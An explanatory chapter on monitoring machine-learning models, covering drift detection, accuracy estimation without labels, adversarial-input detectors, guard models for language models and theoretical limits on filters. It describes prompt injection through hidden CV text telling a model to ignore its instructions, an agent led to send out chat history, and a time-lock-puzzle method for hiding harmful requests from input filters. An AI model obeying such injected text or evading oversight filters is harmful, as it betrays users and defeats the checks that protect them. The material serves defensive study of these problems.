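Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that a model's average confidence on new data is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy if the model is calibrated on that data. Calibration means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level, so average confidence must equal average accuracy.

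The actual accuracy of a batch will still differ from the estimate by chance. For batches of 500 patients with the same mix of probabilities as the four above, actual accuracy would be between about 78% and 84.5% in 95% of batches. A drop in a monitor's reading from 81% one week to 79% the next may therefore be due to chance.

The same reasoning gives estimates of other measures. A patient with $p = 0.9$ counts as 0.9 of a correct alert and 0.1 of a false one, and adding up the correct fractions gives an estimate of how many alerts are right. NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, uses this method. Its documentation page *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)* lists good calibration and enough data as conditions for an accurate estimate. Two of the proof's four authors work for NannyML, though their paper also criticises the library for drawing error bands that are much too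 wide.

### When calibration breaks

The formula uses only the model's probabilities, so it can't detect when they no longer match the real chances. Suppose the four patients arrive during a pandemic, when fever is a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. The model still outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95, but the real chances of sepsis are now 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.75. The model's expected accuracy has fallen to 63.75%, but the monitor still reports 81.25%.

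That is concept drift, but calibration can also break under pure data drift. Kivimäki and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which the relation between inputs and answers stayed the same and only the share of hard cases changed, from 20% to 60%. One of their models was a logistic regression, which separates cases with a straight line and so could not fit the circular pattern in the data. Before the shift, its accuracy was 80.1% and the estimate, using recalibrated probabilities, was off by 1.4 points on average. After the shift, its accuracy was 51.8%, barely better than chance, and the estimate was off by 26.8 points, so a monitor would have shown about 79%.

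The logistic regression's confidence had matched its accuracy only on average, over the original mix of easy and hard cases. XGBoost, a more flexible model based on decision trees, could fit the circle. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 87%, and the estimated accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the true value on average. This is encouraging for the method, but the data had only two features, and the researchers warn that XGBoost's good calibration may not carry over to more complicated data.

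A change in how common a disease is can also break calibration. Suppose 38% of a hospital's patients have a condition, and a calibrated model uses a scan to give one patient a 0.6 probability of having it. If the hospital then starts screening healthy people, so that only 5% of its patients have the condition, Bayes' theorem puts the real probability for a patient with the same scan at about 11%, even though the scan is as informative as before.

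*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chest X-rays by varying the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%. None of the estimation methods worked well. The researchers also trained models on each of three public X-ray collections and tested them on the other two. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points for images from the same collection as the training data and 5 points for images from a different one, an error too large to reveal a 3-point drop.

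Two of the methods in that study try to correct for a model's consistent overconfidence. Difference of Confidences starts from the accuracy on labelled validation data and subtracts any fall in average confidence on the new data. If accuracy was 90% and average confidence has dropped from 94% to 89%, the estimate is 85%. In the same example, Average Thresholded Confidence finds the confidence level that 90% of the validation predictions exceeded, and its estimate is the share of new predictions above that level.

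Choosing a method in advance is hard. Average Threshold Confidence had the largest errors overall in Kivimäki and colleagues' simulations, but a version of it did best on the X-rays from other collections. An organisation would need at least some labels from its own data to find out which method works on that data.

**Reweighting old results.** Another approach estimates accuracy from the existing labelled data, giving more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. The carmaker's winter estimate was a simple case, with each labelled night image counting four times as much as before and each day image slightly less. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this method relies on the relation between inputs and correct answers staying the same. It also needs labelled examples of the relevant inputs, so a labelled set with no pictures of snow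 can't show how the model performs in snow.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, instead recalibrate the model's probabilities for the new inputs. Their method beat the alternatives in their own tests on more than 900 combinations of US census datasets and models. It addresses the kind of failure that the logistic regression had, but it would not help with the pandemic patients. Kivimäki and colleagues accept that no estimator can stay accurate under concept drift in general, or even detect the drift without labels.

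**Language models.** The same limit applies to classifiers that screen for unsafe content. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trains a small extra model, called a probe, to estimate whether each verdict from a safety classifier is correct. The average of the probe's scores gives the classifier's accuracy as long as the scores remain calibrated to current traffic, but drift can make them miscalibrated.

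The speed of drift also affects how well monitoring works without labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a method that reliably tracks gradual change but fails when the relation between inputs and answers changes abruptly. Checking calibration also requires fresh labels from time to time, so "label-free" monitoring is better described as monitoring that uses few labels.

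### Inputs unlike the training data

Drift tests work on batches, but a carmaker may also want to know whether a single image is too unusual for the model to be trusted with it. An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the training data one input is. The simplest method treats low model confidence as a sign of an unusual input, although models can also be very confident on inputs unlike any in their training data. A monitor can also turn each image into a vector and measure its distance to the nearest training images. Or it can use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal inputs, and flag images that are rebuilt badly as unusual.

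To set the threshold, the carmaker needs ordinary images that it did not use for training. It might score 1,000 of them and put the threshold at the level that only 50 exceed, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. This takes no labels, but the images must be representative. If they all come from summer, the monitor will raise far more alarms in winter. Even if the rate is truly 5%, the monitor will raise 50,000 false alarms per million ordinary images, so the carmaker would probably need a much stricter threshold.

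A developer can set the false-alarm rate in advance, but the detection rate depends on which unusual inputs appear. A score that detects blurred images well may do badly on snowy ones. *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for designing and testing such monitors, therefore lets a developer choose a kind of unusual input, such as noisy images, and tune the monitor to detect as many of those inputs as possible while keeping false alarms under a limit. If a monitor tuned this way detects 90 of 100 noisy test images, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 84% to 96%, and applies only to noise like that in the test.

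A model can handle unusual inputs correctly. For example, images from a new brand of camera may have slightly different colours without causing errors. It is more dangerous when the model fails on inputs that look normal. The carmaker's training data included night images, so a pedestrian at night may get a normal score even though the model misses 40% of such pedestrians. Kivimäki and colleagues recommend using input monitoring alongside confidence-based estimates, because a model's confidence is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

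| Method | Data needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | Baseline and current shares in each bin | Sizeable changes in one feature | Concept drift; changes within a bin |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Baseline and current values of an ordered feature | Any change in one feature, including trivial ones in large samples | Concept drift; changes in how features relate |
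| Distance between whole batches | Baseline and current records with all features | Changes spread over many features | Concept drift that leaves the inputs alone |
| Control chart or CUSUM | Predictions and their labels | Rising error rates, whatever the cause | Anything recent, if labels are late; cases that never get a label |
| Confidence-based estimate | Calibrated probabilities, and some past labels to calibrate them | Falls in accuracy that the model's confidence reflects | Errors the model makes confidently; concept drift |
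| Reweighted old results | Labelled baseline data and current inputs | The effect of a changed mix of familiar inputs | Concept drift; inputs with no labelled counterpart |
| Out-of-distribution score | Representative ordinary inputs | Single inputs unlike the training data | Errors on familiar-looking inputs |

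## How hostile inputs are detected

Drift tests compare large groups of inputs, so they are poor at catching a single hostile one, which an attacker has chosen to get a particular result. It may be the only one of its kind that month, and it can look ordinary. Suppose one loan applicant in 10,000 has learned which answers raise the credit score a bank gives them. Even if all these applicants claim high incomes, they add at most 0.01 percentage points to the high-income bin, and the population stability index stays near zero. An out-of-distribution score may not flag them either, because they try to resemble people who repay.

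Strange inputs are often not malicious. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who examined deployed systems with millions of users, point out in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that it is hard to tell whether a model has received a new kind of input or is under attack. A road sign might look odd because of snow, or because of a sticker designed to fool the model. Training on more pictures of snowy signs should fix the snow problem, but an attacker can respond to retraining by designing another sticker.

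### Images and records

An attacker can change a model's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. The simplest detectors look for traces of the alteration in the image itself, such as fine-grained noise that cameras don't normally produce. In a loan application, the equivalent is an improbable combination of entries, such as an age of 21 and fifteen years in the same job.

Other detectors use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Suppose someone alters a picture of a stop sign so that the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign. The activations may still be unlike those of real speed-limit signs. To check, the carmaker records the average activations $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ on clean images, along with their covariance $\Sigma$, which captures how much they normally vary and how they vary together.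 For a new image with activations $h$ and predicted class $c$, the detector computes a squared distance:

$$d^2 = (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

If a single activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 is three standard deviations from the average, so $d^2 = 9$. The detector raises an alarm if the distance is larger than nearly all the distances the carmaker measured on clean images.

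A detector can also compare the model's predictions before and after a small transformation, such as a slight blur. A real stop sign still looks like a stop sign after blurring, but an alteration that someone tuned to exact pixel values may stop working. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ and $T$ is the blur, the detector can use this score:

$$s = \sum_c \left|p_c(x) - p_c(T(x))\right|$$

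Suppose these two signs are the model's only possible outputs. For a clean stop sign, the probability of "stop" might drop from 97% to 95%, giving a score of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. For the altered one, the probability of "speed limit" might drop from 90% to 30%, giving a score of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A bank could do something similar by rounding an applicant's income to the nearest thousand and checking whether the decision changes, but this could also flag an honest applicant whose income is just above the cut-off.

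Video allows a similar comparison without any transformation. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that a model's predictions vary a lot from frame to frame when someone puts a deceptive object in front of the camera, and they suggest treating this variation as a possible sign of an attack. Kang and colleagues use much the same pattern in their flicker rule to find ordinary mistakes, so after an alarm the carmaker would still have to work out whether an attack had caused it.

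Attackers sometimes use unaltered images, such as a stop sign on a poster, which a car should ignore. The usual image datasets don't label printed signs differently from real ones, so there is little data for training a detector to reject them. Evtimov and colleagues still prefer adding separate detectors to retraining the main model, because other software often depends on the model's outputs, which makes the model slow to update.

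### Signs of probing

Attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues found that this was true even when the attacker knew every software component and all of the model's parameters. A monitor can therefore look for repeated attempts.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, counted the queries used in simulated attacks on an image classifier. An attack took about 7 queries on average when the attacker had full access to the model, and 63 when the attacker could see only its outputs. After the researchers trained the classifier on images altered by attacks, a standard way to make a model harder to fool, the averages rose to 21 and 72. Successive queries were often slight variations on the same image.

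The monitors in this study store the last 50 queries and raise an alarm if a new one is too similar to any of them, so an attacker who needs more queries leaves more evidence. One monitor compares images directly and flags pairs in which no pixel differs by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. Another, called Blacklight, reduces images to short codes that near-identical images tend to share. Blacklight caught between 59% and 93% of the simulated attacks and did better on the classifier that had trained on attacked images.

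This kind of monitor can detect an attack without recognising any single image as hostile. Eykholt and colleagues compare it to a limit on failed log-ins, which locks an account without proof that a thief is guessing passwords. Like that limit, it can also penalise legitimate users. A bank that flags ten near-identical loan applications will catch someone testing which income gets approved, but also a customer comparing loan sizes. Comparing applications across accounts can reveal coordinated probing, but it also makes innocent applications more likely to match others.

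### Why language models confuse data with instructions

The hostile part of a language model's input may be a sentence in plain English. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains why the model might follow it as an instruction. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the NCSC.

His example is a recruitment system that asks a language model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to the CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A recruiter who opens the file won't see this text, but the model processes it with the rest of the CV.

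SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, for example in the name field. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. David C accepts that developers can make attacks harder by marking the CV as data or training the model to give priority to their own instructions. But these techniques don't change how the model works, so he doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

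In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. How often attacks succeed depends on the model and the type of attack, but his argument is a good reason to plan for some attacks to succeed.

### Guard models

A developer can use one guard model to screen a language model's inputs and another to screen its outputs. The input guard can stop a request before the main model processes it, and the output guard can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at Anthropic that evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it, because some answers look harmless out of context.

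As OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers traditionally train a guard on thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a written policy. The guard never receives the policy itself, so developers must retrain it whenever the policy changes.

Harmless examples matter as much as attacks when training a guard. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed guards at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data include harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Without such examples, a guard might learn to flag anything about hacking and block requests from people who defend networks.

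A guard that checks an answer while the model is still writing it should be trained on data that shows where the harm begins, but the available labels usually cover whole answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guards from Alibaba, describes an automatic way to find where the harm begins. Software cuts an unsafe answer off after a given token, generates several continuations, and measures the share that an existing guard classifies as unsafe or controversial. If the share reaches a set threshold, the harm may have begun by that token. But language models can also continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, so another model judges whether the text so far is already unsafe. The earliest token that meets both conditions is labeled unsafe, along with every token after it.

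OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a piece of content and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends it for new harms and for developers who lack training examples. However, it is slow and needs a lot of compute, and a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

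A guard that is itself a language model also has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the smaller model scored 0.51 on a test of resistance to prompt injection, compared with 0.64 for the model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI tested the smaller model as a chatbot, a use the company advises against, so the scores don't show how often someone could mislead it when it works as a guard.

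### Missed attacks and blocked users

Most guards produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to act. As with a drift monitor, this choice involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of guards that Meta uses and gives away. One of them, PromptGuard 2, caught 97.5% of English-language attacks in Meta's tests with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a service received a million messages a day and 100 of them were attacks, a guard with those rates would miss two or three attacks and block about 10,000 harmless messages each day.

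Large services therefore aim for much lower false-alarm rates. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a guard refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests get a weight of 50, missed attacks get 5, and false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks get 2. Cutting false alarms on ordinary requests from 1% to 0.5% lowers this average as much as catching another 5% of attacks, since $50 \times 0.5 = 5 \times 5$. These weights make sense for a service where almost every request is harmless. A developer with fewer users, or with a model that could help with something more dangerous, might reasonably give missed attacks more weight.

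*PGuard* (2026) describes another guard from Alibaba, which uses separate thresholds for different categories of risk, and for requests and answers. A developer could, for example, set a low threshold for weapons and a higher one for insults.

### Cost and delay

Checking every message with a second language model can double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A cascade reduces the cost by using a cheap classifier for clear cases and a more expensive one for doubtful cases.

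The low-compute classifier is often a probe, which takes the main model's activations as input. The main model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a simple probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

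Kramár and colleagues' cascade has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If the probe's score is $p$, the rule is:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{use the larger model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The cascade sent about 8% of requests to the larger model and made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

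In Anthropic's cascade, a high score from the probe sends the exchange to a larger classifier rather than blocking it. The final score is a weighted average of the two (55% probe, 45% classifier). The system can therefore tolerate many false alarms from the probe. In a month-long trial that scored real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Some of those flagged were presumably real attacks, so 0.05% isn't the false-alarm rate. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's earlier single guard, but the larger classifier never examines an attack that the probe scores too low.

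Chatbots usually display an answer while still writing it, so a check at the end comes too late to stop the user reading something harmful. *PGuard* scores the answer token by token and adds between 0.82% and 2.26% to the processing time of a 122-billion-parameter model. With token-by-token scoring, a single odd token could interrupt a harmless answer, so Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens.

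A smaller guard is faster but may miss more attacks. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens. The smaller version takes 19 milliseconds but caught fewer attacks, 88.7%, at the same false-alarm rate. OpenAI sometimes runs its slow guard in the background so the user doesn't have to wait, but harmful text may appear before the system intervenes. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that this kind of checking had used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

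### One CV, from upload to log

Suppose the recruitment system has a full set of guards, and the language model can use a tool that enters scores in a database of candidates. The recruiter uploads the CV with the hidden text and asks for a score. The request is harmless, so the input guard passes it. Software then extracts the CV's text, including the hidden part, and a guard has to screen that text too. This is why Chennabasappa and colleagues designed PromptGuard 2 to check documents and web pages as well as users' messages.

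A long CV may need more than one check. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, by Shavit (2026), who works for the security company Silverfort, describes a procedure that standardises the text's spacing, decodes any encoded passages and splits the text into overlapping segments. It screens each segment separately, then combines the results in case hostile instructions are spread over several segments. It took up to three times as long as a single check.

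Suppose the segment with the hidden text gets a probe score of 0.6, and the developer has set $\tau_1$ at 0.2 and $\tau_2$ at 0.9. The segment goes to the larger guard. If that guard flags it, the system withholds the CV from the language model and refers it to a person, because a security specialist's CV might mention prompt injection for good reasons.

If the guard misses the hidden text, the model may give the candidate top marks. The output guard is unlikely to flag this, since "suitable for interview" is the kind of answer the recruiter expects. Meta also has an experimental tool, AlignmentCheck, which examines an agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. In Chennabasappa and colleagues' example, a travel website contains hidden instructions for an agent to send the user's chat history to an outside address, and AlignmentCheck halts the agent when it turns from planning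 the trip to summarising the chat. The CV is a harder case because giving a candidate a high score is part of the task.

The damage now depends on what the system allows the model to do. David C advises designers to focus more on limiting the system's actions, using safeguards that don't rely on a language model, than on keeping hostile text away from the model. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A candidate can't invite people to interviews or open other candidates' files, so the model shouldn't be able to either while it processes the candidate's CV. Ordinary code can enforce this whatever the model outputs. For example, it might let the model enter one score in one record and leave the invitations to a person. The hidden text could still get the candidate an undeserved score, but it couldn't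 make the model leak everyone else's CVs.

David C also advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed requests can be an early sign of an attack. If the model scoring CVs tries to send an invitation, the code blocks and logs the attempt. Scoring never requires an invitation, so an alarm on this event should rarely be false. The recruiter can then search the log for other CVs with similar text and score them again. The log contains a lot of personal information, which the employer has to protect.

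If the guards missed a CV whose hidden text only raised its score, none of this would reveal it. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for an employer who can't accept that risk.

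## What can be proved, and under which assumptions

Researchers have proved that some kinds of monitor have limits that no improvement in design can remove, and that certain monitors meet specific guarantees. All of these results depend on assumptions, which an organisation has to check against its own model and users. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real product and environment.

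### Two hospitals with the same readings

Imagine two hospitals that use the same sepsis model and the same monitor, which receives no labels. Each hospital has 1,000 patients, and the two sets of records are identical, so the model makes identical predictions. At hospital A, the model is right about 900 patients. At hospital B, a virus has changed what a fever means, and the model is right about only 600. The monitor has the same data in both places, so it has to produce the same estimate of accuracy. An estimate of 90% is perfect for hospital A and 30 points too high for hospital B. The best compromise is 75%, which is wrong by 15 points at both. For any estimate $\hat a$,

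$$|\hat a - 0.9| + |\hat a - 0.6| \ge 0.3$$

so at least one of the two errors is 15 points or more.

Neither data from a million patients nor a different drift test would help, because the records would still be identical. A confidence-based estimate wouldn't help either, because its formula assumes that the model is calibrated, which can be true at no more than one of these hospitals.

The monitor is also exactly as likely to raise an alarm at hospital A as at hospital B. If its designer limits the false alarm rate at hospital A to 5%, the monitor will detect the failure at hospital B at most 5% of the time.

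*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. It supposes that someone knows exactly the original distribution of inputs and labels, $p_s(x,y)$, and the new distribution of inputs, $p_t(x)$. They can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $p_t(y|x)$, the chance of each label for each new input. Anyone who knew $p_t(y|x)$ could also build the best possible model for the new data, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that model.

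Two common assumptions are strong enough to give an answer. Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. Patients with a given set of features are as likely to be infected as before, and no new kinds of patient appear. Under label shift, only the share of infected patients changes, and the symptoms of infected and healthy patients stay as they were.

These assumptions can lead to different answers from the same data. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have an infection. A blood test is positive for 90% of infected patients and 40% of the others, and a simple model predicts an infection whenever the test is positive. The model is right 75% of the time, and 65% of tests are positive. A year later, only 45% of tests are positive. Under label shift, this means that 10% of patients are now infected, and the model's accuracy is

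$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.63$$

Under covariate shift, a patient with a positive test still has a 69% chance of infection, and a patient with a negative test still has an 86% chance of being healthy. The model's accuracy is then

$$0.45 \times 0.69 + 0.55 \times 0.86 \approx 0.78$$

The test results can't show which figure is right. A few dozen confirmed diagnoses probably could, because 10% of patients would be infected under label shift and 39% under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and show that the two assumptions lead to different error rates for every classifier.

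The same paper introduced Average Thresholded Confidence, one of the label-free methods described earlier. In the paper's experiments, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of previous methods, although the researchers accept that the method must fail on some kinds of shift. Such estimates can still be useful despite the theorem, but a buyer should ask which kinds of shift they assume.

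### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The carmaker can train an out-of-distribution detector on ordinary images, but it has no examples of the strange images that will turn up later. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when training can work anyway. They call detection learnable if some training procedure gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error, given enough ordinary examples. The same procedure must do this for every combination of ordinary and unusual inputs under consideration.

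If any combination of ordinary and abnormal data is possible, detection is not learnable, because the two can overlap. For example, a grey, blurred image could be an ordinary picture of fog or the output of a broken camera. The best decision depends on how often each occurs, and ordinary images contain no information about broken cameras.

Detection can be unlearnable even when ordinary and strange images don't overlap. A new image that falls between the training images could be strange, or it could be an ordinary one that the finite training set missed. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable if the family of possible detectors has limited complexity (a finite "VC dimension"), can reject any given input, and can accept infinitely many inputs. For standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible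 inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel can take only a finite number of values, but there are so many possible images that the result gives the carmaker little practical assurance.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable in some cases. If there are only finitely many ordinary distributions to consider, it is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly the best possible for ordinary inputs and for all the unusual inputs at once. They say their theory covers images that clearly differ from the ordinary ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

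Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic. Fang and colleagues' definition requires a limit, set in advance, on how much data is needed to reach a given accuracy. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider procedures that collect data until they have enough, with no such limit. Some of the negative results then become positive.

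In the clearest case, the carmaker knows that every unusual image is more than a distance $\tau$ from every ordinary one. It can then accept any new image within $\tau$ of a training image and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unusual image, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as the training set grows. If the ordinary images also lie within a region of known size, the carmaker can work out in advance how many training images it needs. Without a gap or some other condition, such as distributions whose density varies smoothly, the absence of overlap does not guarantee reliable detection, however many training images the carmaker collects.

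It's hard to know whether real images have such a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri think detectors may do well in practice because the usual test data have convenient properties like this one.

### Detecting altered images

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that noticing that someone has tampered with an image is not much easier than classifying the image correctly despite the tampering.

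Suppose a detector can cope with any alteration that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. It classifies the original stop sign correctly, and it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and copes with alterations of up to 4 levels:

1. Run the detector on the image. If the detector accepts the image, use its answer.
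2. If the detector rejects the image, search all the images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that answer.

The search always succeeds, because the original stop sign is within 4 levels of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within 4 + 4 = 8 levels of the original, and in that range the detector never accepts an image and gets it wrong. So the answer is "stop sign". In general, if $x$ is the original, $\hat x$ the altered version and $x'$ the image that the search finds,

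$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

A detector that works up to distance $\epsilon$ therefore gives a classifier that works up to $\epsilon/2$. Tramèr proves the converse too.

The search would take far too long for this classifier to be practical. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. An impressive detector would then imply an equally impressive classifier, so researchers can check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's reported results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks for which the best known classifier reached 30%.

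Tramèr thinks it more likely that the dozen teams' claims were wrong than that the teams had made a breakthrough without noticing. Most of them had used fixed tests, in which the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks.

The theorem does not rule out good detectors. Detection helps a little, since it doubles the distance, and someone may yet find a way to use slow computation to make classifiers more robust. The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the inequality above, which the usual measure for stickers does not. It covers only detectors that check one image at a time. A monitor that compares successive queries, like the ones Eykholt and colleagues tested, has additional information, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

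### Instructions that a fast filter can't find

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on guard models that filter a model's inputs. The result applies to a filter whose developer can try prompts on the model during training, but which has no access to the model's internal workings and runs much faster than the model.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create and slow to solve. The sender multiplies two prime numbers to get $n$ and chooses a number $r$. To solve the puzzle, the recipient squares $r$ over and over, $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time:

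$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

With the primes 7 and 11, $n$ is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings modulo 77 give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Dividing $2^{10} = 1024$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$ leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that nobody can skip the squarings without knowing the primes.

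An attacker can encrypt a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. Language models use random digits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker has a simple model write an innocent-looking prompt using this string instead. The target model recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

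Ball and colleagues' main theorem is that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a language model for which such attacks exist. They admit that this model may behave in a contrived way. No one has shown that today's chatbots decode hidden puzzles, and the theorem can't be used to estimate how many real attacks a filter misses. But it rules out a proof that fast external filters work for every possible model. The researchers compare it to other theoretical weaknesses that seemed artificial until someone exploited them, such as the flaw that cost users of the Ethereum cryptocurrency more than $60 million in 2016.

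A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, which might scramble the hidden digits. Ball and colleagues show that this can fail too, if some text watermark survives the kinds of rewriting the filter does.

The theorem does not rule out probes, because they have access to the model's activations, or filters with as much computing time as the model. If the hidden request produces an obviously harmful answer, such as instructions for a bomb, an output guard can also catch that answer.

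A second theorem concerns output filters, but only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce outputs whose harm no efficient filter can detect, even one that runs for longer than the model. In their construction, whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle inside it.

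Ball and colleagues use these results to argue against a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to use a guardrail for more autonomous systems, in the form of an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail has to be as capable as the system it checks. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a guardrail would still use the untrusted system. This is a reasonable question about cost, but it isn't part of the proof. A company might well pay for a slow, powerful guardrail on a few important actions, such as every request that would trigger a payment.

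### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

In the PromptGuard 2 example, 100 of a million requests were attacks, or one in 10,000. A guard with a detection rate of 99% and the same false-alarm rate of 1% would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The chance that a flagged request is hostile is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

or slightly less than 1%.

Better detection would hardly change this, because a guard that caught every attack would add only one true alarm. Half of the alarms would be true only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.01%, roughly the share of requests that are attacks. In the trial described earlier, Anthropic's guard flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 had been an attack, at most a fifth of those flags could have been correct.

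A second guard could check the alarms raised by the first, an arrangement called a cascade. If both guards had the same rates and made mistakes independently, about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But a harmless question about hacking that confuses one guard will probably confuse the other too. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are harder for every team, so the programs tend to fail together, and using several of them adds less reliability than it would if their failures were independent.

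A cascade can tolerate many false alarms from its first guard, because each one triggers only another automatic check. If an analyst has to spend two minutes on each alarm instead, finding 99 attacks takes more than 300 hours of work.

### What a clean test record shows

A vendor might report that its system passed 1,000 tests without a single failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, another paper from 1993, model each input as an independent trial with the same probability of failure, $p$. The probability of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set this to 5%:

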